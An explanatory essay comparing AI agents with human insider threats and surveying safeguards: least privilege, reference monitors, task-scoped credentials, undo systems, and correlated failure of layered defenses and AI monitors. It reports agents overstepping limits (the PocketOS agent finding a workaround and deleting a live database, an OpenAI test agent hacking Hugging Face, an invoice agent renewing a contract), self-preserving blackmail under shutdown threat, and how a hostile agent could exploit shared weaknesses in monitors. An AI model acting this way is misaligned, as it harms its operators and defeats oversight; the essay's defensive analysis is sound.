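An insider-threat program covers employees from hiring to departure. The employer screens applicants, then gives each new employee only the access the job needs. It reviews that access at least once a year and whenever the employee changes jobs, because people tend to keep permissions they no longer use. Separation of duties divides a sensitive task among several people. Under the two-person rule, for example, a large bank check needs two officials' signatures. Logs record what people do, and software compares this with their usual behavior and with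 that of colleagues in similar jobs. When someone leaves, the employer closes all their accounts. The threat of dismissal and prosecution is also supposed to discourage wrongdoing.

The guide applies the same ideas to backups, with one person making them, another restoring them and a third taking the tapes off site. It also recommends test restores from a random, unannounced past date, so that a dishonest backup administrator can't prepare for the test. Insiders in CERT's collection had deleted backups, stolen backup media and sabotaged the systems that made the copies. In another case, a programmer at a financial institution planted hidden code that deleted or altered 50,000 records. The backups restored the records and also contained evidence that he had written the code.

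Monitoring depends on someone interpreting the results correctly. An analyst at another financial institution came in every Sunday and copied 20,000 mortgage applicants' records to a USB drive. His employer noticed the Sunday visits but thought he was hardworking. Over two years, he took and sold more than two million records. Gardner and colleagues warn that if misconduct is already under way when monitoring begins, the software may treat it as normal.

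### How many insiders mean harm?

Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026) analyzes 7,490 incidents at 354 organizations. Negligent staff caused 53% of them, malicious insiders 27%, and outsiders using stolen credentials 20%. These groups roughly match faulty, hostile and manipulated agents, respectively, although someone who manipulates an agent acts through it, while a thief with a stolen password acts directly.

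DTEX, a security vendor, sponsored the study. Its *Insider Risk Costs Hit $19.5M USD Per Year* uses the results to argue that insider-risk management and AI agent security are "quickly converging", which would suit DTEX's business.

The percentages are also inexact. The study's averages per organization are 13.8 negligent incidents, 6.3 malicious ones and 5.3 credential thefts, or 54%, 25% and 21% of the total. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cost of Insider Incidents Surges 20% to Nearly $20m* reports the 53% and 27% as shares of cost, but the $4.7 million it gives for malicious incidents is 24% of the $19.5 million total. By any of these measures, negligence accounts for about half. Some incidents counted as negligent may have been malicious, since a careful saboteur would try to make the damage look like a mistake.

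The average negligent incident cost $747,107 and the average malicious one $742,125. Employers therefore have little reason to prepare only for malice or only for mistakes, although a few disastrous incidents can be obscured in an average.

### An agent and an employee compared

| | Employee | AI agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Needs real access to be useful | Needs real access to be useful |
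| Speed | Often slow enough for a colleague to step in | Can destroy a database in seconds |
| Numbers | Different people have different weaknesses | Many copies can share one weakness |
| Deterrence | May fear dismissal or prison | Has no job or freedom to lose |
| Testing | Remembers earlier tests | Can repeat a test thousands of times from the same starting point |
| Logging | Leaves only a partial record, and has a right to privacy | Can work entirely through tools that record every action |
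| Stopping | Suspension may harm an innocent person | A pause harms nobody directly |

The comparison holds mainly because human insiders and AI agents both need access to do their jobs. A database administrator must be able to change the database, and so must an agent doing the same job. Access reviews and least privilege apply to agents almost unchanged, because they limit what an insider can do regardless of motive.

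Agents act so quickly that after-the-fact monitoring is much less useful. Organizations in Ponemon Institute's study took an average of 67 days to contain an incident, while the PocketOS agent deleted the live database in nine seconds. Agents also have no normal working hours, so activity on a Sunday isn't a warning sign. But an agent with one narrow job may behave more regularly than any employee, which would make unusual actions easier to spot.

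Copies of a model don't always make the same mistake. In Wang and colleagues' reconstructions, the same model often caused harm in one run and avoided it in the next. But the copies have the same training, so a misleading instruction that fools one is likely to fool others. A second copy is therefore a poor substitute for a second person when an action needs two approvals.

The two-person rule also deters employees from attempting an attack. Gardner and colleagues note that people are less likely to act maliciously if they need a colleague's help, presumably because the colleague might report them. Nobody knows whether the risk of being reported would deter an agent. Threats may even prompt an agent to act maliciously, as the threat of shutdown did in Anthropic's blackmail experiment, though that setup was artificial.

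The clearest advantage agents have over employees is that a department can test and log them more thoroughly. It can give an agent the same task 1,000 times with small variations, which no employee would tolerate. Such tests can still miss rare failures, and complete logs take work to set up. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) cites one study in which every agent framework examined lost at least 30% of the evidence needed to trace causes, and another in which fewer than 20% of the companies surveyed monitored their agents' behavior across sessions.

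In daily work, the most important difference may be that an agent is easier to stop than an employee. If an alarm is wrong nine times out of ten, an employer couldn't decently suspend staff whenever it goes off, but could pause an agent for ten minutes while someone checks. The pause may delay work, but it doesn't damage anyone's reputation or career.

### Why distrust costs less with software

Among people, grievances can lead to sabotage. In one of CERT's cases, a systems administrator at a financial firm heard that bonuses would be half their normal size. He complained, then planted code that took down nearly 2,000 servers at the head office and 370 at branches. (He had also bet on the firm's share price falling.)

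CERT researchers have therefore studied positive deterrence, the reduction of insider risk by treating staff well, for example through fair pay, flexible hours and supportive managers. In *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (2016), Moore, Perl and colleagues surveyed people who worked on insider threats and got usable answers from 23 organizations. Organizations whose staff felt better supported had less misbehavior. Each extra point on the support scale went with about one point less on the misbehavior scale (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 2.71).

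This evidence is weak. One person at each organization estimated both how well supported the staff felt and how often they misbehaved, so someone with a low opinion of their employer might have reported both low support and frequent misbehavior. The survey also can't show that good treatment prevents misbehavior, and Moore and colleagues warn against generalizing from it. Still, the result agrees with earlier research on misconduct at work.

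They also simulated an organization with about 1,000 employees. The simulation produced about six insider incidents in 20 years, and half as many when staff became dissatisfied 50% less often and recovered 50% more often. The model assumes that incidents come from disgruntled employees, so having fewer of them was bound to reduce incidents, and the result illustrates the theory without testing it.

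*Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence*, a later article about this research, explains why adding controls can make an organization less safe. Most insider incidents involve people who started out loyal. Heavy monitoring and restrictions can weaken that loyalty, because employees may resent losing freedom and privacy. The article still describes controls as essential and recommends combining them with treating employees well.

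There is no comparable evidence that an agent becomes less loyal when a department removes its permission to delete backups. A department can therefore restrict an agent much more tightly than it would a colleague, as long as the agent can still do its job.

Restrictions can have a different side effect on agents, though. A blocked agent may look for a workaround, as the PocketOS agent did. Treating the agent kindly probably wouldn't prevent this, but removing stray credentials would help.

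Distrust of agents can also affect the people who use them. An agent's logs record what employees asked it to do, and frequent approval requests interrupt their work. If managers use those logs to judge staff, they may cause the resentment that Moore and colleagues worry about.

### Should agents count as insiders?

Some security writers already call agents insiders. In a sponsored post on the website of ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, the company QA calls them a "new class of insider" and argues that an agent can cause a catastrophe without a motive if it has too many permissions and too little oversight. Officers of SailPoint and BeyondTrust, security companies that may benefit if customers agree, make similar arguments in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026).

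CISA published a revised guide to insider threats on September 9, 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*. SecureWorld reports that the guide covers the use of AI to deceive employees but not the risk from a company's own AI agents.

Others object to the suggestion that agents have turned on anyone. Some headlines called OpenAI's test agent "rogue" after it broke into Hugging Face. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, who disagrees. He thinks the agent did what OpenAI had asked and found a way to cheat. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, accepts "rogue" as a word for behavior far outside what OpenAI intended, but he doesn't mean that the model had developed malicious goals. He adds that hacking another company was clearly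 not an acceptable way to do the task.

These views are compatible, because the security writers are mainly concerned with access and Woodward with motives. An employee who broke into another firm's office to meet a deadline might have no grudge, but the employer would still have an insider problem. Calling an agent an insider is useful if it prompts a department to review the agent's permissions, but misleading if it leads staff to look for greed or resentment, the usual motives of human insiders.

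### Can an "agentic insider" pass every test?

Chu uses the term "agentic insider" for an agent that has learned subtly wrong goals in training, without any attacker. The survey makes the strong claim that no evaluation before deployment can detect such an agent, because "by definition" it behaves correctly under evaluation and goes wrong only in deployment.

This is true only because of how Chu defines the term. Similarly, no bank can detect a perfect forgery, by definition, but a bank can't infer from this how many of the forgeries it receives are perfect. Real agents with bad habits do fail tests, as every Claude model did on Anthropic's login test.

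Chu's own recommendations also leave room for detection. One kind of agentic insider behaves normally until a particular condition, its dormant trigger, sets off the harmful behavior. For this kind, Chu recommends research into the model's internal workings, which a developer can examine before release. Such methods may not be good enough yet, but that is a much weaker claim than saying no evaluation could ever work.

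The claim is more convincing for agents that change after deployment. Chu describes how an agent with long-term memory may drift from its intended behavior as it gains experience. A test before deployment can't examine memories the agent hasn't formed yet. Chu cites simulations in which behavior changed significantly after about 1,000 interactions, but treats that number as a rough estimate. A department can respond by retesting the agent with its current memory or clearing that memory.

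Screening a job applicant can't reveal a grievance that they will develop five years later, so companies keep reviewing employees' access after hiring them. An agent that has passed its tests needs the same continuing review.

### How much of control research does an ordinary firm need?

Control research assumes that an AI model may be trying to defeat the safeguards around it, and asks whether they would hold anyway.

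Interest in this kind of threat extends beyond AI developers. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) drew on interviews and a workshop with experts from industry, government and civil society. The experts ranked threat modeling of AI systems that attack their own hosting infrastructure fifth for cost-effectiveness, but not among the ten most important priorities. They ranked permission frameworks for agents third for importance. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for companies that sell security testing or agent monitoring. RAND, the research institute behind it, had independent reviewers check for bias.

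An ordinary firm needs to assume that its agent may take any harmful action its access allows. It usually doesn't need to work out how the agent might disguise its intentions, since a block on deleting backups works whatever the agent intends. AI developers have a harder problem, because their agents help write the software for future models and safeguards, and a deliberate flaw in that work could look like an accidental bug.

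An ordinary firm has a similar problem if its agent needs a dangerous power, such as correcting customer records, because false changes could look like genuine ones. The firm then needs spot checks that the agent can't predict. It also has to keep the agent from changing its own logs, permissions or approvals, since the agent could otherwise remove these safeguards before doing something they were meant to prevent.

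## Which safeguards work whatever the cause of a harmful action?

A block on deleting backups protects only the backups. To cover everything an agent can do, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes that a reference monitor outside the model check each request, regardless of why the agent made it.

### Why put the rules outside the model?

Researchers spent years trying to make image-recognition models resistant to attack, but attackers kept getting past the defenses. The paper predicts the same for language models. It also notes that plain-language instructions often leave unclear what the user has authorized, and that a model may behave differently from one run to the next. A reference monitor compares each request with a written rule, so the same request always gets the same answer.

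The argument from history is weaker than it used to be. The paper says that attackers always seem to succeed with little extra effort, but in Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers given 15 attempts against Claude Opus 5 succeeded only 2% of the time. The points about unclear instructions and varying behavior would hold even if nobody attacked the agent.

Written rules are also easier to improve safely than models are. If a department narrows a rule and changes nothing else, the agent can't gain new powers. But a new model may be less safe than the one it replaces. Opus 4.8, for example, was somewhat easier to manipulate than Opus 4.7 in several settings.

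The paper takes its principles from decades of work on operating systems and networks. For the database maintenance agent in the earlier example, they would mean the following:

- Under least privilege, the agent has only the access its current task needs. While it deletes unused volumes, it can't read customer records.
- Under complete mediation, every request goes through the reference monitor. A rule against deleting live volumes is useless if the agent can open a command line and delete them there.
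- Tamper resistance means that the agent can't change the reference monitor or its rules.
- Information-flow control limits where data may go after the agent has read it. The agent might have good reasons to read customer records and to post on a public status page, but nothing from the records should end up on the page.

People can undermine these safeguards by approving requests they don't understand or by writing rules that are too loose, so the paper also recommends that designers plan for human mistakes.

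The paper then examines eleven published attacks on agents, including ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Claude Code, and lists the principles each product failed to apply. All eleven cases involved a failure to control the flow of information. Six also involved excessive privileges, three incomplete mediation, two a lack of tamper resistance and two a human weakness. These counts are approximate because the paper describes more failures in two of the cases than its summary table lists.

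The cases show that old principles fit new attacks, but not how many attacks those principles would stop. The researchers matched failures to principles in hindsight and didn't rebuild the products to test whether the attacks would then fail. An outside attacker was also behind every case, so the claim that the same protections work against faulty and hostile agents rests on how a reference monitor operates. It blocks a request to delete a live volume regardless of why the agent made it.

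Failures to control information flow are the most common and the hardest to fix. Ordinary software can label data by its source and track the labels, but a language model mixes everything it reads, so it is safest to assume that anything it writes may contain something from every source. After an hour's work, nearly everything the agent wrote would carry every label, and strict rules would stop it from sending anything.

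A simpler precaution is to avoid giving one agent a combination of tools that would let it leak data. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that use agents, recommends reviewing an agent's tools in combination as well as individually. Access to sensitive data and the ability to send messages may each look acceptable, but an agent with both can send the data to outsiders.

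### One request, from the ticket to the log

Suppose an employee asks the maintenance agent to free up space by deleting volume 14, which someone has labeled "unused". The safeguards below come mostly from OpenAI's guide and *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026), which describes a design for agents that manage companies' servers. Neither reports measurements of how well they work.

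The agent signs in with its own account, so the log shows whether it or the employee deleted the volume. The systems it uses must also be able to identify the person it is working for, and Podala Narasimha proposes that they allow only actions that both the agent and that person are permitted to take. This check, which Tymshare's compiler lacked, stops a junior employee from using the agent to delete something they aren't allowed to delete.

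Next, the agent needs a credential. When the task begins, the company's software creates a task token, which records who asked for the work and what it covers. The software that runs the agent exchanges this token for a credential that can delete volume 14 and nothing else, and that expires after, say, ten minutes. With a credential this narrow, the PocketOS agent couldn't have deleted the live database.

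Short-lived credentials help less if old ones are left where an agent can find them. Maiti (2026), in *Caging the Agents*, describes nine agents at a healthcare technology company. One agent had 12 keys to other services in a single settings file. Maiti, who runs a security company, recommends giving the keys to a small separate program called a credential proxy. The agent sends its request to the proxy, which adds the key and passes the request on, so the agent never sees the key. An agent could still misuse the proxy, so the proxy also limits where requests may go and how many the agent can make.

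The request to delete volume 14 now reaches a gateway, which checks it against the rules. The check has to cover the details of a request as well as its type. In Podala Narasimha's example, an agent may be allowed to change how many copies of a program are running, but changing the number to zero shuts the program down. Since the "unused" label on volume 14 may be wrong, the gateway could query the storage system to find out whether a database is connected to the volume and when data was last written to it. The storage system then applies its own rules, in case the gateway is faulty or the agent bypasses it.

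If the volume belongs to a live system, the gateway holds the request until a person approves it. The approval soon expires and covers only that request, so the agent can't use approval for volume 14 on volume 15. The approver should see what the storage system reports about the volume, because the agent's description may be wrong. Podala Narasimha is stricter and wouldn't let agents delete anything in live systems, only propose deletions for a person to review.

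Even after the deletion is approved, the storage system just hides the volume for 14 days, and the agent's credential can't shorten that period. The agent also can't edit the log, which records who asked for the deletion, which rule applied, who approved it and what changed.

If something goes wrong, staff have to stop the agent and cancel its credentials separately. OpenAI warns that a stopped agent may already have passed a valid token to another service, and that canceling a credential doesn't halt a job under way.

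Now suppose volume 14 actually holds the live database. If the agent asks to delete it by mistake, the gateway refuses the request because a database is connected to the volume. If an outsider uses a ticket to instruct the agent to delete the duplicate at the second site too, the agent's credential doesn't cover that deletion. A hostile agent might try to disconnect the database first so that the volume looks unused, but it would need another credential to do that, and the record of recent writes would still show that the volume was in use. If all these checks failed, staff would have 14 days to notice that their database was missing.

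Podala Narasimha thinks the most likely harm involves no attacker. An agent keeps restarting a program that has failed because of a fault in a database elsewhere, and each restart makes the outage worse. A cap on how often the agent may change the same thing stops the loop, and a person then takes over the problem.

### The invoice agent and the subscription

Some harmful actions pass every check. OpenAI describes an invoice-processing agent that notices the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. The agent tries to renew it so that it can keep processing invoices. The vendor is on the approved list and the amount is within the limit, but the renewal commits the company to a contract.

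An employee would probably recognize the renewal as a new commitment and ask someone. Conventional software would stop because its rules don't cover renewals. An agent may conclude that the renewal is part of its job. OpenAI's remedy is to limit the agent's authority to its task, here paying approved invoices, and to send any new commitment to a person.

OpenAI also suggests asking what harm an agent could still do with all enforced limits in place, which it calls the effective blast radius. For the maintenance agent, this might be an outage while staff bring back a hidden volume, plus the exposure of any data the agent has read. A related measure is the worst thing an agent can finish before someone else has to make a decision. If every deletion in a live system needs approval, the maintenance agent can't finish one alone.

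OpenAI advises customers to use controls that still work when agents are "mistaken or misaligned", even though it sells AI models and so has little reason to play down what training can do.

The subscription also shows that rules can't capture everything a user means, which is a serious objection to relying on them. Someone had to foresee that an invoice agent might sign a contract, and perhaps nobody will foresee a case like the payroll file saved among temporary files. Even a simple instruction such as "do not share sensitive data" requires someone to decide, case by case, what is sensitive. Podala Narasimha accepts that a policy can forbid requests known to be harmful but can't determine whether a permitted request is wise.

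The objection is correct, so the agent's judgment still matters inside the limits. The limits remain necessary because they cap the loss when that judgment fails. A second model can also review requests and flag doubtful ones that no rule covers. OpenAI considers such reviews useful but says they should never be the only protection against something that must not happen.

### Who writes the rules?

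Safeguards can also make agents less useful. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* reports that Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, completed only 75% of 112 simple file tasks, such as copying or deleting a file, mostly because its built-in rules blocked access to files outside the project folder. One user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its deletion protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

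The slowdown is usually less of a problem. Maiti estimates that running an agent in a sandbox adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection, while the model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond.

The bigger difficulty is deciding what the rules should be, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes as an unsolved problem. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs in advance, but an agent may get a different task every hour, in ordinary language, and need more permissions halfway through.

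Researchers know how to enforce a precise policy, but turning a user's request into one remains unsolved. Existing systems typically have a language model write the policy and don't check the result, which brings back the problem the policy was meant to solve. A proper check would have to show that the request and the policy agree about every action in every situation, and ordinary language is too ambiguous for that.

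This is a strong objection to giving a general office assistant wide access and hoping that software will work out the right limits. It matters much less for an agent with one narrow job, such as the maintenance agent, which handles a few kinds of request. An administrator can write rules for each kind by hand but will still miss some cases, so it helps if staff can reverse what the agent has done.

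### Undo for agents

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEX*, proposed building an undo feature into the software that runs an agent. They argued that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check the code beforehand. The agent would therefore act first, and the user would then decide whether to keep or reverse the result.

Patil and colleagues offered two methods for undoing a model's changes to a database. The database can treat a change as provisional until the user accepts it, which guarantees that the change can be undone but may keep other users waiting. Or the model can write a command that reverses the change, which avoids the wait. That command may be wrong, so GoEX tries it on a small artificial database first. They described this design but didn't measure how well it worked.

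Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, did test undo, with a group of agents that repair faults in cloud systems. A repair works like this:

1. The system records its current state and calculates a severity score from the number of alerts, broken service commitments and unhealthy machines.
2. An agent carries out a repair of up to 20 commands. No other agent can change anything in the meantime.
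3. The system calculates the score again. If it is no higher than before, the repair stays. If it is higher, or the system has crashed, an undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the last.

In one example, a faulty update raises the score from 15 to 30, and the undo agent brings it back to 15. The comparison comes at the end because a good repair can temporarily make things worse, as in another example where the score rises from 15 to 22 before falling to 11.

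STRATUS refuses commands that it can't reverse or replaces them with ones it can, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. On two sets of test problems, its success rate was at least 1.5 times that of earlier agents, and Chen and colleagues attribute much of this to its ability to undo a failed repair and try another. Undo can therefore make an agent more useful as well as safer. The tests used GPT-4o and other models that are now old, so the gain may be different today.

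The severity score alone determines whether STRATUS reverses a repair. An agent that altered ten customer records or copied them elsewhere would set off no alert, so STRATUS would not undo the action. This kind of undo protects much better against an agent's mistakes than against deliberate harm.

YoloFS, the file system presented in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, holds an agent's changes in a separate area and leaves the real files unchanged until the user accepts them. After each command, it also shows the agent which files have changed and lets the agent go back to an earlier version.

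A test of YoloFS used 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command, such as a code formatter that deleted documentation, did hidden damage. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the remaining three, it mistook the damage for normal behavior, but the user could still reject the changes. The projects had at most 41 lines of code, so the damage was probably easier to spot than in a real project.

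YoloFS didn't make the agent less capable of routine work. With it, Claude Code completed 99% of 112 simple tasks and needed the user's attention 0.4 times per task, compared with 98% and 0.9 times without it.

A hostile agent wouldn't reverse its own damage, but it couldn't accept its own changes, so the user could still reject them if they noticed the damage during the review. The record of earlier versions also has to be stored where the agent can't alter it. Git, for example, keeps its history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete.

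Newer systems address other weaknesses. *AgentRewind* (2026) returns both the agent and its environment to an earlier state but keeps a memory of the failed attempt, so the agent can try something else. According to *POLAR* (2026), people can inspect the undo steps of systems like STRATUS only after the agent has acted. POLAR is designed to work out how to undo an action before the agent takes it.

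Few of these ideas have a track record in everyday use. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memories and other data between tasks, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) found that the evidence for rollback and similar practices comes mainly from code repositories and test systems, with a single study of agent applications in production. A department that relies on rollback should test it the way it tests restoring a backup.

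### Where undo ends

Restoring an earlier state can destroy good work done since. Suppose an agent changes a price list by mistake on Monday and customers place 40 orders on Tuesday. Restoring Monday morning's copy of the whole database would correct the price list but also delete the orders.

*EvoUndo* (2026) measured this problem in 300 tasks that required reversing one change to an agent's own software while keeping a later, legitimate change. Restoring a complete snapshot failed every time. Restoring only the values that the unwanted change had touched always worked if the later change affected a different part, but worked in only 159 of 300 cases if both changes affected the same part. A more elaborate method, in which a language model wrote the recovery steps, did worse.

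A hostile agent that could roll back a whole database could undo a week of other people's work without deleting anything. It is therefore safer to let an agent reverse only its own recent changes and leave larger restores to staff.

Other actions cannot be undone. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly: a complete record of that state must exist, whoever wants to restore it must be able to do so without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen the changed state or acted on it.

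An email to the wrong customer or a published document fails the last condition as soon as someone reads it. The sender can delete the document or apologize, but readers still know the contents. A payment usually fails the second condition, because the recipient has to agree to return the money. Even a full refund may come too late for a company that needed the cash to pay its staff. Reading a secret can also be irreversible, because the agent may already have passed it on.

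Many of the tools that agents use can take irreversible actions. Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools, of which 333 only read data or otherwise changed nothing, and classed 115 of the other 203 as irreversible. The ratings are drafts made with AI help. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them, also with AI help, he kept 75, moved 67 to a more serious class and moved six to a less serious one, so the drafts may understate the problem.

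For actions that can't be undone, the safeguard has to work beforehand. A payment system can refuse amounts above a limit, and a network can block destinations that aren't on an approved list. A company can also delay actions so that they can still be cancelled, for example by holding an agent's outgoing emails for ten minutes and its payments until the next morning, but this helps only if someone checks them during the delay.

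### Which safeguards does only a hostile agent call for?

The table compares the main safeguards under the three assumptions about an agent. An asterisk marks safeguards that a department would need only if it assumed the agent might be hostile.

| Safeguard | Faulty agent | Manipulated agent | Hostile agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short-lived credential limited to the task | Keeps a mistake within the task | Limits what an outsider can order | Limits what the agent can choose to do |
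| Policy check outside the agent | Stops forbidden actions | Stops forbidden actions | Stops forbidden actions if the agent can't get around it |
| Approval of one exact request | Catches visible mistakes | Catches unexpected requests | Helps if the approver sees facts from another source |
| Delayed deletion | Gives staff time to notice | Gives staff time to notice | Gives staff time to notice, if the agent can't shorten the delay |
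| Changes held for review | The agent or the user can reverse them | The user can reject them | The user can reject them but gets no help from the agent |
| Cap on repeated changes | Stops runaway repairs | Slows the damage | Slows the damage |
| List of approved destinations | Stops some misdirected data | Blocks many leaks | Blocks many leaks |
| Rules and logs the agent can't change | Seldom matters | Needed | Needed |
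| Fewer privileges while reading outsiders' text | Little effect | A main protection | Little effect |
| Preview of what a command will change | Often enough | May expose the attack | Little effect |
| Spot checks the agent can't predict* | An ordinary sample is enough | An ordinary sample is usually enough | Needed if the agent must have a dangerous power |
| Review of all the agent's earlier work after an incident* | Checking for the same mistake is enough | Checking work since the attack is enough | Needed |

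Only two rows have an asterisk, and both deal with harm that looks like normal work. Mistakes or prompt injection are enough to justify the safeguards in all the other rows. For example, rules and logs that an agent can't change are useful even if the agent isn't scheming. In one of the eleven published attacks, an outsider got a coding agent to edit its own settings and give itself more freedom.

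Even a department that finds the idea of a hostile agent far-fetched should therefore want nearly everything in the table. Taking the idea seriously mostly means that each safeguard has to work better, because a hostile agent may look for gaps in the rules that a faulty one might never come across.

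## When do several layers of protection fail together?

Suppose three safeguards protect a database from deletion, and each fails one time in 100. If their failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01).

Safeguards often aren't independent, so one event or weakness can defeat several layers at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) gives the example of a Boeing 747 whose engines all stopped when it flew through volcanic ash. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) mentions a DC-10 whose three hydraulic lines all ran through a part of the fuselage that an accident destroyed.

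### What a shared cause does to the odds

The beta-factor model gives a simple estimate of the effect by assuming that a fixed share of each layer's failures, called beta, comes from causes that disable every layer at once. The NASA presentation *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* (Jones, 2025) puts the typical share at a tenth.

With a beta of a tenth, each of the three safeguards fails 0.1% of the time from a shared cause and 0.9% of the time on its own. The chance that all three fail is therefore

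0.001 + 0.009³ ≈ 0.001

or about once in a thousand, which is a thousand times as often as the first calculation suggested.

Extra layers soon add little protection. One layer fails one time in 100, two fail together about one time in 925, and three about one time in 999. However many layers the department adds, the chance that they all fail together can't fall below one in 1,000. Halving the share of failures that have a common cause would roughly halve that chance, so after the second layer it is worth looking for what the layers have in common.

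Jones's figure of one tenth is a rule of thumb for engineered systems and may be far too low for a set of IT safeguards. If one administrator's credential can switch off all three safeguards, anyone who gets hold of it can delete the database, so the three count as one layer. At PocketOS, one token could delete both the live volume and its usual backups.

### An opponent can look for the shared weakness

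Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, report experiments in which programs written by separate teams had quite strongly correlated failures, partly because all the teams found the same parts of a task difficult. Software engineers had once hoped that such programs would fail independently. Because they don't, multiplying their failure rates underestimates how often they fail together. Using several versions was still a lot more reliable, on average, than using one.

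They apply this to security with the example of the internet's 13 root name servers, which help computers find addresses. Fires and floods at 13 sites are close to independent. An attacker who has to guess a different password for each server needs about 13 times the effort of breaking into one. But an attacker who finds a flaw in software that all the servers run can break into all 13 with hardly more effort than one.

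Littlewood and Strigini also give a formula for two detectors that look for attacks. If detector A misses a share Q<sub>A</sub> of attacks and detector B misses a share Q<sub>B</sub>, the chance that both miss the next attack is

Q<sub>A</sub> × Q<sub>B</sub> + covariance

The covariance is positive if both detectors tend to miss the same attacks, and negative if each is good at catching what the other misses. Suppose there are two equally common types of attack, and three detectors that each miss 10% of attacks overall:

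| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A misses | 1% | 19% | 10% |
| B misses | 1% | 19% | 10% |
| C misses | 19% | 1% | 10% |
| A and B both miss | 0.01% | 3.61% | 1.81% |
| A and C both miss | 0.19% | 0.19% | 0.19% |

Detectors A and B together miss nearly ten times as many attacks as A and C, although all three look equally good when tested separately. Multiplying the average miss rates doesn't reveal this difference, because it gives 1% for either pair.

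The averages hold only if the two types of action keep arriving equally often, which is reasonable to assume for accidents. A hostile agent that has discovered the weakness can choose type 2 every time, and it then gets past A and B 3.61% of the time. Choosing the type gains it nothing against A and C. A department that expects an opponent should judge a pair of safeguards by the type of action they handle worst. Past accidents are a poor guide to this because they show only how often a shared weakness mattered when nobody was looking for it.

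Littlewood and Strigini distinguish three ways to make layers less alike. Designers can separate the layers, for example by running them on different machines. They can force the layers to differ, for example by using different software. Or they can choose layers that are each strong where the others are weak, as with A and C. The last approach is the most promising against an opponent, but it requires knowing how each layer performs against each kind of attack, and published tests often give only an average.

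### Can an extra guard make a site less safe?

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear facilities. Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards could increase the risk. Guards have access and weapons, so each new one is also a possible insider threat. According to a database cited in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded facilities outside the nuclear industry.

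Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces Sagan's comparison with aircraft engines. An extra engine can keep a plane flying if the others stop, but it can also catch fire and destroy the plane. Sagan assumed that 40% of engine failures destroy the plane in this way. If each engine also has a 1% chance of failing and the plane can fly on any one engine, the chance of losing the plane is 1.0% with one engine, 0.8% with two and 1.2% with three. The third engine increases the risk because it adds another possible fire and almost no further protection against engines stopping.

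Guards may also be less careful when they believe the others will notice a problem, which Sagan calls social shirking. Norman suspects that this happened with NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed even though more than 100 people had reviewed it. The crash was apparently caused by switches installed upside down.

Managers may also take more risks because they feel protected. Sagan explains the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 this way. A joint in its booster rocket had two rubber seals. Managers dropped their objections to launching in freezing weather when an official reminded them of the second seal, but the cold had stiffened both. Other researchers blame pressure to launch or NASA's rules for accepting risk, so the example doesn't show how common such overconfidence is.

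Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that more guards can also make an insider less dangerous. A larger force has enough people for a two-person rule. One traitor could decide a fight between five guards and three attackers, but probably not if there were 20 guards. Bunn also pointed out that no public data showed how strong the effects Sagan described were. In one of Sagan's models, each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off every guard's effectiveness, so a force of six is useless. If each extra guard instead reduces the others' effectiveness by 5% of its current level, a larger force quickly becomes almost certain to succeed.

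Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, also thought the pitfalls of redundancy had been overemphasized. He separates failures that spread from one component to another, like an engine fire, from those with an outside cause, like volcanic ash. Adding a component can introduce a new failure that spreads, while failures with an outside cause can happen however many components there are.

Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, simulated Sagan's argument. As the simulated site hired more guards, security improved at first, then declined because the site's ability to supervise them stayed the same. The simulation assumes that poorly supervised guards are easier to recruit as traitors, so it doesn't show that this happens at real sites. But it suggests checking whether anyone has time to supervise a new guard before adding one.

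### An AI monitor as a guard

Some departments set one AI model to monitor another. The monitor reads an agent's requests and raises an alarm or pauses the agent if something looks wrong. Whether the monitor could make the department's database less safe depends mainly on its access. If it can only read requests and pause the agent, its failure leaves the database about as safe as it was without a monitor. If it also holds an administrator's credential, it is one more program that can delete the database.

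Even a monitor with little access can share a weakness with the agent. The monitor has to read much of what the agent reads, so a planted instruction in a support ticket may reach both. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites research in which attackers combined separate attacks on a model and its guard to get past both. The paper also argues that an AI model makes a poor reference monitor, because nobody can state exactly which requests it will refuse, let alone prove that it will refuse them.

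People may rely on the monitor too much. An employee who approves deletion requests may check them less carefully after the monitor has passed them, and a manager may give the agent wider permissions because it is monitored. A department can limit this by setting the agent's permissions as if there were no monitor. It can also occasionally test approvers with a harmless request they should refuse.

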